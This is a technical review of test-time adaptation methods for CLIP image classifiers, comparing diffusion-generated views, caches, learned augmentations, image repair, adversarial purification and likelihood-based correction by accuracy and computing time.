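The two later times are too short to include making 63 pictures with an ordinary generator. Even if tuning took no time, ten seconds would leave at most 0.16 seconds per picture, and the A6000 time would leave 0.06 seconds. Zanella and Ben Ayed's two minutes on an A100 works out to 1.9 seconds per picture.

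A very fast generator wouldn't close the gap on the A6000 either. At 0.05 seconds per picture, the fastest rate Feng and colleagues quote, generating the 3.15 million pictures for ImageNet would take about 44 hours. That would leave 7.5 hours for DiffTPT's tuning, but TPT alone took 19.5 hours on the same GPU with fewer steps and views.

Both groups probably timed DiffTPT on pictures they had saved beforehand, which is how its code works. A ratio between 2.6 and 2.9 is plausible for four tuning steps instead of one. These figures understate DiffTPT's full running time by a factor of 20 or more.

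Some other entries in the BoostAdapter paper's efficiency table are doubtful too. The table lists 64 views for DiffTPT, although the original method uses 128. It lists 14.4 GB of memory for DiffTPT, three times TPT's figure. This might mean that a generator was running after all, but it can't have made 63 ordinary pictures in the reported time. The table gives DiffTPT's cross-dataset accuracy as 66.92%, which is the score of a different method, PromptAlign, while the rest of the paper gives 65.47%.

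### Faster generators

Feng and colleagues point to three ways to speed up generation. Token merging combines similar parts of the picture so that the network has less to process. Distillation trains a generator to reach the same result in fewer denoising steps. A consistency model, the fastest of the three, turns noise into a finished picture in one step or a few. They quote 0.5 seconds to generate ten images with a consistency model, 140 times faster than their standard generator.

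If a method generates $N$ pictures at $g$ seconds each and then tunes for $u$ seconds, the time per test image is

$$T=Ng+u$$

Generating 63 pictures at 0.05 seconds each ($N=63$, $g=0.05$) still takes 3.15 seconds, five times as long as the whole TPT procedure on Feng and colleagues' hardware. The next table applies the formula to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, for the 63 pictures that DiffTPT uses and the seven that IT3A uses. The totals are estimates for one GPU, based on published timings per picture, and exclude separate tuning time.

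| Generator | Seconds per picture | Total with 63 pictures | Total with 7 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from 70 seconds per ten pictures | 7.0 | 255 days | 28 days |
| Standard, from 36 minutes per ten test images | 3.4 | 125 days | 14 days |
| On the A100 that Zanella and Ben Ayed used | 1.9 | 69 days | 8 days |
| Consistency model | 0.05 | 44 hours | 5 hours |

A generator would have to produce 105 pictures per second to make 63 in the 0.6 seconds that TPT needs in total, but the consistency model produces 20 per second. Software improvements could help. Feng and colleagues report speed gains of 25% from TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for optimising networks, and 100% from memory-efficient attention. If the two gains multiply, the standard generator's time would fall from 125 days to 50.

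More GPUs can also shorten the wait. The pictures for a test image don't depend on each other or on the prompt being tuned, so 63 GPUs could each make one at the same time. A user would then wait a few seconds for an answer, but the total computation would stay the same.

#### Does a faster generator keep the accuracy?

Feng and colleagues don't report DiffTPT's accuracy with any of these generators, so their published accuracies shouldn't be combined with the 0.5-second figure. The faster model would have to accept a CLIP image embedding as input. It might also produce the wrong object more often or vary its pictures less, and either could remove a gain of one or two points.

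Huang and colleagues' run of DiffTPT may come closest to a test of faster generation. It took 21 seconds per test image, which leaves at most a third of a second per generated picture if they made all 63. DiffTPT had no clear advantage over TPT in their results, but without the generator's settings, we can't tell whether speed was the reason.

A direct test would run DiffTPT with each generator on the same test images and count the images that only one version classifies correctly. It should also have people judge the generated pictures, because two generators could reach similar accuracy with different kinds of mistakes.

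### What IT3A saves

IT3A reduces both generation time and tuning time. It generates seven pictures instead of 63, which cuts generation time by a factor of nine. Tuning takes 0.33 seconds per test image, compared with 1.08 for DiffTPT, according to *Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation*. Tuning is faster because the adapter acts on image embeddings that the encoder has already produced. The text embeddings stay fixed, so the program can compute them once and reuse them for every image.

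IT3A's faster tuning saves 0.75 seconds, which hardly matters with the standard generator because seven pictures take between 24 and 49 seconds to generate, depending on which of Feng and colleagues' timings is right. A consistency model would generate them in 0.35 seconds, bringing the whole procedure to about 0.7 seconds, close to TPT's 0.6. This estimate excludes the one-off request for GPT-4's templates. IT3A with a fast generator is therefore the most practical form of the idea, but the accuracy of this combination is also untested.

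### Learning from earlier test images

In many applications, the classifier sees a long series of related images, so it can get variety from real images it has already classified, without a generator.

TDA, which Karmanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a small cache for each class. When CLIP is confident about a test image, the program stores its embedding under the predicted class. Later images that resemble the stored ones get a higher score for that class. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the cache adds the following to the score of class $c$ for an image with embedding $e$:

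$$s_c(e)=\alpha\sum_{k:\,y_k=c}\exp\big(-\beta(1-\cos(e,g_k))\big)$$

Here $g_k$ is a stored embedding, $y_k$ is its predicted class, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the cache, and $\beta$ sets how quickly a stored image loses influence as similarity falls. With $\beta=5$, a stored image with a cosine similarity of 0.9 is weighted by 0.61, and one with a similarity of 0.6 by 0.14. The calculation needs no gradient step.

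BoostAdapter adds crops of the current image to this cache. It makes 64 crops, keeps the tenth with the most confident predictions, and stores those under their predicted classes for this classification only. The table compares these methods using ViT-B/16. Accuracy is in per cent. Unless noted otherwise, Zhang and colleagues measured the times on an RTX 3090.

| Method | Natural-shift average | Cross-dataset average | Seconds per image | Needs earlier test images |
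|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.20 | 63.58 | 0.012 | No |
| TPT | 60.81 | 65.10 | 3.4 | No |
| DiffTPT | 60.65 (samples) | 65.47 (samples) | 216 (V100) | No |
| TDA | 63.89 | 67.53 | 0.084 | Yes |
| BoostAdapter | 65.57 | 68.68 | 0.089 | Yes |
| ETTA | 64.38 | 68.93 | 0.023 (A6000, ResNet-50) | Yes |

TDA is about 40 times faster than TPT on the same GPU and more accurate on both groups of benchmarks. EuroSAT accounts for 64% of TDA's cross-dataset lead, and for much of DiffTPT's, but TDA is still ahead by an average of 1 point on the other nine datasets.

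Part of TDA's lead may come from better prompt wording. Dastmalchi and colleagues list TDA among the methods that put generic phrases such as "a high-resolution photo of a" before the class name, and averaging such templates helps CLIP even without adaptation. In TTA-VLM, the best method using earlier images reached 44.9% under natural shift with ResNet-50, below TDA's published 46.6%.

#### An even smaller cache

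ETTA, from Dastmalchi and colleagues, replaces the stored images with one running average for each class. When an image with embedding $v$ arrives and CLIP's prediction is class $i$, the program updates that class's average $m_i$ and its total weight $s_i$:

$$m_i\leftarrow\frac{s_i m_i+e^{\cos(w_i,v)}v}{s_i+e^{\cos(w_i,v)}},\qquad s_i\leftarrow s_i+e^{\cos(w_i,v)}$$

where $w_i$ is the text embedding of the class. Every image contributes, not only the confident ones. The weights are nearly equal, because typical CLIP similarities of 0.22 and 0.28 give weights of 1.25 and 1.32. In practice, $m_i$ is close to the plain average of all images that the program has assigned to the class, including the wrong ones.

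ETTA processed ImageNet in 19 minutes, one minute more than unmodified CLIP. TDA took 25 minutes and TPT took 19.5 hours. The ETTA and TDA timings are easier to trust than DiffTPT's because neither method depends on images generated beforehand.

Newer methods need almost no computation for adaptation. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) proposes TTC, which takes CLIP's three most likely classes and compares the test image with up to 16 stored images from each. For each candidate class, TTC temporarily adds the test image to the stored ones and measures how much this changes the group's relation to the other candidates' groups. Adding a dog image to the stored dog images should change this relation very little, so the final score favours the class with the smallest change.

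On an RTX A5000 with ViT-B/16, TTC took 24.5 seconds for all 50,000 ImageNet images, and TDA took 272 seconds. Oh and colleagues computed the image embeddings beforehand and used no augmentation, so these times cover only the adaptation. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for CLIP, encoding the images would add ten minutes. TTC reached 71.57% accuracy on ImageNet, and TDA reached 69.51%. Under natural distribution shift, TTC averaged 61.76% without augmentation and 65.73% with ten augmented views per image. Augmented views of the test image therefore still help when a cache is available, at least on these benchmarks.

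#### When there is no useful stream

A cache can't help with the first image, and it helps little until it contains examples of the right classes. TTC falls back on CLIP's initial prediction when its cache is too sparse. Errors can also spread, because the method stores images under their predicted labels and uses them to classify later ones.

The benchmarks favor cache-based methods because each test set has one style or subject. Oh and colleagues also shuffled the whole set before each run, so examples of every class arrived throughout. A cache would be much less useful in a phone app that receives unrelated photographs from different users. DiffTPT avoids this problem by treating each image separately.

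TDA keeps only a limited number of embeddings per class, so the IT3A paper overstates the burden when it objects that TDA must retain every image in the stream. ETTA keeps a single average. But both methods carry information from one image to the next, which some applications may not allow.

One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a cache might work even for a single image. When BoostAdapter used only crops of the current image, its natural-shift average was 65.34%, compared with 64.85% using only earlier images and 65.57% using both. If this holds up, ordinary crops beat DiffTPT by several points in DiffTPT's own setting, with a small fraction of the computation.

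The figure is surprisingly high, though, compared with the 62.3% average of ZERO, which also uses confident crops without tuning. BoostAdapter reports a search for the best cache size but doesn't state which images were used for it, and this could explain some of the gap. Different text templates could also explain some of it. An independent run of the crops-only version would take only about an hour and a quarter for 50,000 images.

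On corrupted photographs, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 32.17% for BoostAdapter and 27.28% for CLIP. Nearly half of the gain comes from defocus blur, where accuracy rises from 26% to 60%. The other 14 types of corruption improve by 2.8 points on average, and none by more than 4, so the blur result may be an error.

### Learning which views to make

MetaTPT, by Lei, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MetaTPT*, stays with a single test image and simple edits but adjusts the edits to suit that image. Each view is an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch, slant, rotate or flip the picture. Six numbers define it:

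$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&t_x\\c&d&t_y\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The program starts with 64 random crops and 64 rotations of up to 30 degrees. It then does the following.

1. It adjusts the crops by gradient descent so that CLIP's predictions become more confident while the average embedding stays close to that of the original image.
2. It moves the rotations a small way towards the adjusted crops, which keeps the two sets different.
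3. It tunes the prompt so that the two sets produce similar predictions and embeddings.
4. It combines the predictions for the original image and both sets of views to give the answer.

With ViT-B/16, MetaTPT averaged 62.15% accuracy under natural shift, 1.3 points above TPT. Almost all of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose by 5.3 points. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on ImageNet-V2, barely changed on ImageNet-Sketch and fell by 0.3 points on ImageNet-R. Changing a picture's geometry can bring a small or tilted object into view, but it can't change the picture's style, for example from a cartoon to a photograph.

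The cross-dataset results are more even. MetaTPT averaged 66.46%, 1.4 points above TPT, and beat it on every dataset except EuroSAT, nine of the ten. Lei and colleagues attribute the improvements to the learned transformations, but MetaTPT also changes the tuning objective and predicts from the views as well as the original image. Their comparison with fixed augmentations compares MetaTPT with TPT as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

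MetaTPT needs neither earlier images nor an external collection. It must take longer than TPT, because it uses twice as many views and backpropagates through the image encoder to adjust them, but it avoids 63 runs of a diffusion model. Lei and colleagues also tried learning the transformations once per dataset and reusing them, which lowered accuracy by 0.39 points. That version might suit a user who has unlabelled images from the target domain and wants faster answers.

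### Generating or collecting images once

DiffTPT's running time grows with the number of test images because it generates new pictures for each one. An alternative is to generate pictures for each class name and compare every test image with them. Generating 63 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 2.5 days at 3.4 seconds per picture, and the same pictures could be reused for any number of test images. The prompt would also name the object to draw, which makes wrong content less likely.

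SuS-X works in this way. Dastmalchi and colleagues list its average across ten datasets as 61.76% with ResNet-50. CuPL, which uses written descriptions of the classes but no pictures, averages 60.2% on the same datasets. The pictures may add about 1.6 points, with almost half of that coming from EuroSAT. One drawback is that they show typical members of each class and don't adapt to the style of a particular test image.

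Real photographs can replace generated ones. RA-TTA retrieves images from an external collection for each test image, so it needs a large collection that covers the classes, and room to store its embeddings. Preparing the collection is quick compared with generating images. At the 82 images per second that Zhang and colleagues measured for CLIP, encoding a million photographs takes 3.4 hours. In the same time, Feng and colleagues' standard generator would make the pictures for about 56 test images. Retrieved photographs show real objects, but they can show the wrong ones, and the collection may lack rare subjects.

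### Using a larger classifier

The simplest way to use more computation is to run a better model once. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, unmodified ViT-B/16 beat DiffTPT with ResNet-50 by 9.6 points under natural shift and 3.2 points on the cross-dataset benchmarks. Changing the backbone therefore helped more than generating 63 pictures per image, and it needs no stream of images or external collection.

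At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, ViT-B/16 could classify almost 18,000 images in 216 seconds. A classifier 100 times slower would still take only 1.2 seconds per image. People often use small classifiers because memory is limited, but a device that can't hold a larger classifier is unlikely to have room for a diffusion model.

A user could combine DiffTPT with a larger classifier, but generating the images would take just as long. DiffTPT's lead over TPT is also smaller with ViT-B/16, which suggests that the gain shrinks as the classifier improves.

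## Experiments that use diffusion to repair images or correct the classifier

DiffTPT uses a diffusion model to generate many varied pictures of what the test image seems to show. Repair methods instead generate one picture, a cleaned-up version of the test image, and give it to the classifier. Likelihood methods add noise to the test image, measure how well the diffusion model predicts that noise, and adjust the classifier until the prediction improves, without generating a new picture. Both repair and likelihood methods start from the pixels of the test image, whereas DiffTPT's generator receives only an embedding.

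Starting from the pixels rather than from CLIP's embedding matters most when the image is corrupted. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured CLIP's embeddings of small photographs under 15 corruptions at five strengths. As the corruption got worse, the embeddings of different classes moved closer together, and the variance between classes correlated with accuracy at 0.98. Such an embedding gives a generator less information about the image's class, which may be why DiffTPT scored below unmodified CLIP on random noise in Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

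### Repairing a corrupted image

Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Back to the Source* (2023), proposed diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which treats each test image separately.

1. The program adds noise to the test image, ideally enough to hide the corruption but not the object.
2. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs removes the noise step by step. It receives no caption or class name.
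3. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture and compares a coarse version of it with a coarse version of the test image. It then changes the picture slightly to bring the two closer.
4. The classifier labels both the test image and the repaired picture, and the program averages the two predictions.

The correction in step 3 is

$$x_{t-1}=\hat x_{t-1}-w\,\nabla_{x_t}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\hat x_0)\rVert_2$$

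where $x$ is the test image, $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the picture that the diffusion model proposes, $\hat x_0$ is the estimate of the finished picture, and $w$ sets the strength of the correction. The function $\phi$ shrinks a picture and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail.

At the most severe level of ImageNet-C, DDA raised the average accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 18.7% to 29.7%, and that of ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, from 39.3% to 44.2%. On the repaired pictures alone, ResNet-50 reached 28.4%, but ConvNeXt-T scored 39.3%, the same as on the corrupted pictures. ConvNeXt-T's whole gain therefore came from averaging its predictions on the corrupted and repaired pictures.

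*Everything to the Synthetic* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists DDA's results for each corruption with a larger network, ConvNeXt-B. The table averages these figures by group, in per cent.

| Corruption | No repair | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of random noise | 47.8 | 57.2 |
| Glass blur, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | 38.1 | 49.7 |
| Defocus, motion and zoom blur | 37.0 | 36.0 |
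| Snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast | 56.9 | 52.4 |

Repair works well on noise and small local distortions, but not on ordinary blur, and it lowers accuracy on fog from 51.5% to 41.9%. This is probably because step 3 preserves the coarse appearance of the test image, which includes the fog. Gao and colleagues also tested DDA on ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. It raised accuracy by 3.6 points with ResNet-50 but lowered it by 0.9 points with ConvNeXt-T.

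### What repair does to clean images

Guo and colleagues ran DDA on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The repair lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 65.1% with ConvNeXt-B and from 83.4% to 61.6% with Swin-B, a Transformer. These figures leave out the averaging in step 4, which should make the drop smaller.

They argue that the pictures are good, since people see no obvious difference, and that the classifier is not adapted to synthetic images. Their method, SDA, fine-tunes the classifier on generated images that have gone through the same repair process. On clean photographs, this recovered 5.5 and 6.0 points, less than a third of the loss in each case. Some of the remaining loss may come from detail that the repair destroyed, which fine-tuning cannot restore.

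On ImageNet-C, SDA beat DDA by 2.5 to 2.9 points. But SDA needs training images for a known list of classes, so it loses some of a zero-shot classifier's flexibility.

The damage can be much greater with CLIP. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried the noise-and-denoise approach in *CLIPure*, using the image generator from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 74.9% to 31.2%. A system that repaired every image it received would therefore need a good way to decide when to ignore the repair.

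### Adding guidance for style

Tsai, Chen and colleagues, in *GDA* (2024), extended repair to paintings, sketches and other changes of style. Their method, Generalized Diffusion Adaptation, guides each denoising step in three ways:

- It makes 16 altered copies of the current picture and changes the picture to lower the entropy of the classifier's average prediction. This is close to TPT's objective, but the gradient changes the image and leaves the prompt alone.
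- It uses CLIP to bring the picture closer to a phrase such as "photo-realistic".
- It compares patches of the new picture with the corresponding patches of the test image, to preserve the content.

At the end, the program keeps the repaired picture only if the classifier is more confident about it than about the original. The update formula, as printed, adds the gradients of all three losses, which would raise the entropy, so it presumably has a sign error.

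The table gives accuracy in per cent with CLIP ViT-B/16. Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs with their textures replaced by those of paintings.

| Benchmark | CLIP | DDA | GDA without entropy guidance | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 72.7 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.7 | 44.9 | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 22.4 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 25.1 |

DDA lowered CLIP's accuracy on all three benchmarks, but GDA raised it by 2.7 to 4.8 points. Nearly all of GDA's gain depends on the entropy guidance, since the style and content guidance alone raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

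This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the diffusion model. TPT lowers a similar entropy without generating anything, and it gained 3.1 points on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch with the same backbone. The gains aren't directly comparable, because Tsai and colleagues started from a CLIP accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch 4.6 points higher than Shu and colleagues did. Running TPT on the same images with the same 16 alterations would show whether the diffusion model is responsible. Like TPT, GDA is also vulnerable to confident mistakes, since both its guidance and its final check favour confident predictions.

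Tsai and colleagues report that GDA takes 3.5 seconds per image and DDA takes 13.5. The DDA figure is the same as the one Gao and colleagues measured on an RTX 2080 Ti, so the GDA and DDA times may come from different hardware.

### Removing adversarial changes

Repair can also protect a classifier from adversarial images. This is called purification, and methods for it follow DiffPure (2022), which adds a fixed amount of noise to an image and then removes it.

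*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the amount of noise to the image. Its method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and compares CLIP's embeddings before and after each one. When the cosine similarity reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and uses the diffusion model to clean the image. The idea is that an attack depends on a precise pattern of pixels, so the embedding changes quickly while noise is breaking up that pattern and settles afterwards. Fu and colleagues set the threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images.

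With DiffCAP, CLIP scored 87.2% on clean ImageNet-R images. It scored 84.4% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 levels out of 255, and 81.1% with up to 4 levels. In similar tests without a defence, Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy fell to zero.

The choice of CLIP encoder hardly affected DiffCAP's results. With ResNet-50, for instance, accuracy on clean ImageNet-R images was 84.2%. CLIP's ResNet-50 model alone classifies only 56% of that benchmark correctly, so DiffCAP probably uses the chosen encoder only to determine when to stop adding noise, and a larger model to classify the images.

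DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image on an A100, half as long as DiffPure, but it loses fine detail. LLaVA, a chat model with a CLIP image encoder, correctly answered 37.1% of questions about text in clean images, but only 28.3% after purification. Purification could also lower accuracy on classes that differ in small markings.

#### A defence that failed under a proper attack

CLIPure purifies the embedding instead of the picture, which takes far less computation. One version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings to move the embedding towards more typical values. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses no diffusion model and moves the embedding according to its similarity to the phrase "a photo of a."

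Zhang and colleagues first reported 72.6% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images for CLIPure-Cos and 65.0% for CLIPure-Diff. They attribute these results in an appendix to a programming error. The attack couldn't compute gradients through the purification steps, so it did not properly test the defence.

CLIPure-Cos had 3.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that needs no gradients. Under the same attack, CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.9% over 13 datasets, compared with 3.6% for unprotected CLIP. But an attacker who knew the defence and approximated its gradients reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to 0.1%. The paper still contains an older table that lists 94.6% for this kind of attack.

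DiffCAP has passed a harder test, though on general questions about images rather than zero-shot classification. Fu and colleagues attacked LLaVA using approximate gradients that took the defence into account, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's accuracy was 65.4% on the attacked images and 69.9% on clean ones.

### Using the diffusion model's error to correct the classifier

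*Diffusion-TTA* (Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to check the answer of a classifier such as CLIP. If the classifier describes the image correctly, the diffusion model should remove noise from it more accurately.

1. CLIP computes a probability $y_j$ for each class.
2. The program mixes Stable Diffusion's text embeddings $\ell_j$ of the class names in those proportions, which gives $c=\sum_j y_j\ell_j$.
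3. It makes 180 noisy copies of the test image, with different noise and different noise levels.
4. Stable Diffusion receives $c$ and predicts the noise in each copy.
5. Gradient descent adjusts CLIP so that the predictions become more accurate. Only small matrices added to CLIP's attention layers change, and Stable Diffusion stays fixed.
6. After five rounds, CLIP classifies the image. The next image starts from the original weights.

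The loss is the average squared error of the noise predictions:

$$L=\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\big\lVert\epsilon_\phi(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;c,\;t)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\phi$ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise $\epsilon$. A lower loss corresponds roughly to a higher probability of the image given the description $c$.

Suppose that CLIP gives a photograph of a malamute 0.6 for husky and 0.4 for malamute. TPT's objective would usually strengthen husky, because husky leads. In Diffusion-TTA, the direction depends on which description helps to predict the noise. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $c$, then with two classes the push on the first class's score is

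$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1}=-y_1y_2\;g\cdot(\ell_1-\ell_2)$$

The last factor can be positive or negative, so the loop can move CLIP towards either class and overturn its initial prediction. However, the factor $y_1y_2$ is close to zero when CLIP gives one class nearly all the probability, as it is in the gradient of TPT's objective. The correction is therefore weak when CLIP is confident in the wrong class.

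The diffusion model also gets the image at a higher resolution than CLIP does, 512 by 512 pixels instead of 224 by 224, so the information limit on DiffTPT's views doesn't apply here.

#### Results with CLIP

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adaptation. In the last column, Stable Diffusion alone classifies each image by finding the class name that gives the lowest error.

| Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Stable Diffusion alone |
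|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57.5 → 60.8 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 70.0 → 71.2 | 58.4 |
| Food | 82.6 → 86.2 | 88.1 → 88.8 | 93.1 → 93.1 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 → 62.8 | 69.4 → 69.0 | 79.6 → 80.6 | 42.7 |
| Aircraft | 17.8 → 21.0 | 22.8 → 24.6 | 32.0 → 33.4 | 24.3 |
| Pets | 82.2 → 84.9 | 85.5 → 86.1 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 85.7 |
| Flowers | 66.7 → 67.7 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 78.8 → 79.2 | 56.8 |

The average gain falls from 2.6 points with ViT-B/32 to 1.1 with ViT-B/16 and 0.7 with ViT-L/14. As with DiffTPT, weaker classifiers gain more from the diffusion model. On aircraft and pets, Stable Diffusion alone was more accurate than the adapted ViT-B/32. But on most of the other datasets, adapted CLIP was more accurate than either model alone, so the method does more than copy the diffusion model's predictions.

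Prabhudesai and colleagues used small samples, with three images per class on ImageNet and five on the other datasets, which makes only 185 pictures of pets. The 0.6-point gain on pets with ViT-B/16 amounts to about one image. The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet is more convincing because it amounts to 45 images out of 3,000.

Diffusion-TTA takes about 55 seconds per image on an A100, or 32 days for ImageNet's validation set. Most of this time is hard to avoid, because a single noisy copy gives a poor estimate of the loss. In a test on ImageNet-A with ConvNeXt-T, adaptation with one copy per step lowered accuracy from 22.7% to 19.8%, while 180 copies raised it to 24.7%. The time per image doesn't grow with the number of classes, whereas classifying with Stable Diffusion alone requires a separate test for every class name.

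### Which use suits which shift

Image repair is the best-supported approach for noise and local distortions. DDA improved ConvNeXt-B by 11.9 points on Gaussian noise. Diffusion-TTA gained 1.9 to 4.6 points on the same corruption when it treated each image separately, although it was tested with other classifiers.

The likelihood method works better on fog if the classifier can keep learning from one image to the next. In that setting, Diffusion-TTA raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy on fog from 32.3% to 65.9%. However, it isn't reliable for every change that affects the whole image. On low-contrast images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 3.6% to 2.7%.

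Repair methods have little to fix in photographs of unusual objects and poses, because the images are already clean. The likelihood method can still test whether "chair" fits a photograph of an overturned chair better than "table" does. Diffusion-TTA gained 2.7 to 4.7 points with three ImageNet classifiers on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and settings, and 2.2 to 4.7 points on ImageNet-A. The diffusion model in these experiments was trained on ImageNet's labelled images and was also updated during adaptation, so CLIP with a fixed Stable Diffusion model might gain less.

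GDA has the most direct evidence from tests with CLIP on changes of style. Prabhudesai and colleagues improved ImageNet classifiers by 1.3 to 5.1 points on ImageNet-R, but didn't test CLIP on any shifted version of ImageNet.

None of the papers on DDA, GDA, SDA, Diffusion-TTA, DiffCAP or CLIPure compares repair, likelihood and generated views on the same classifier and images with the same computing time. GDA's tests with CLIP compare it only with other repair methods, and Diffusion-TTA's tests compare it only with unmodified CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The methods also differ widely in computing time. Diffusion-TTA needs 55 seconds on an A100. In that time, DiffTPT could generate about 29 of its 63 pictures at the speed Zanella and Ben Ayed measured, and DiffCAP could clean 50 images. A fair comparison would give each method the same time per image and include clean photographs, on which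 repair is most likely to reduce accuracy.
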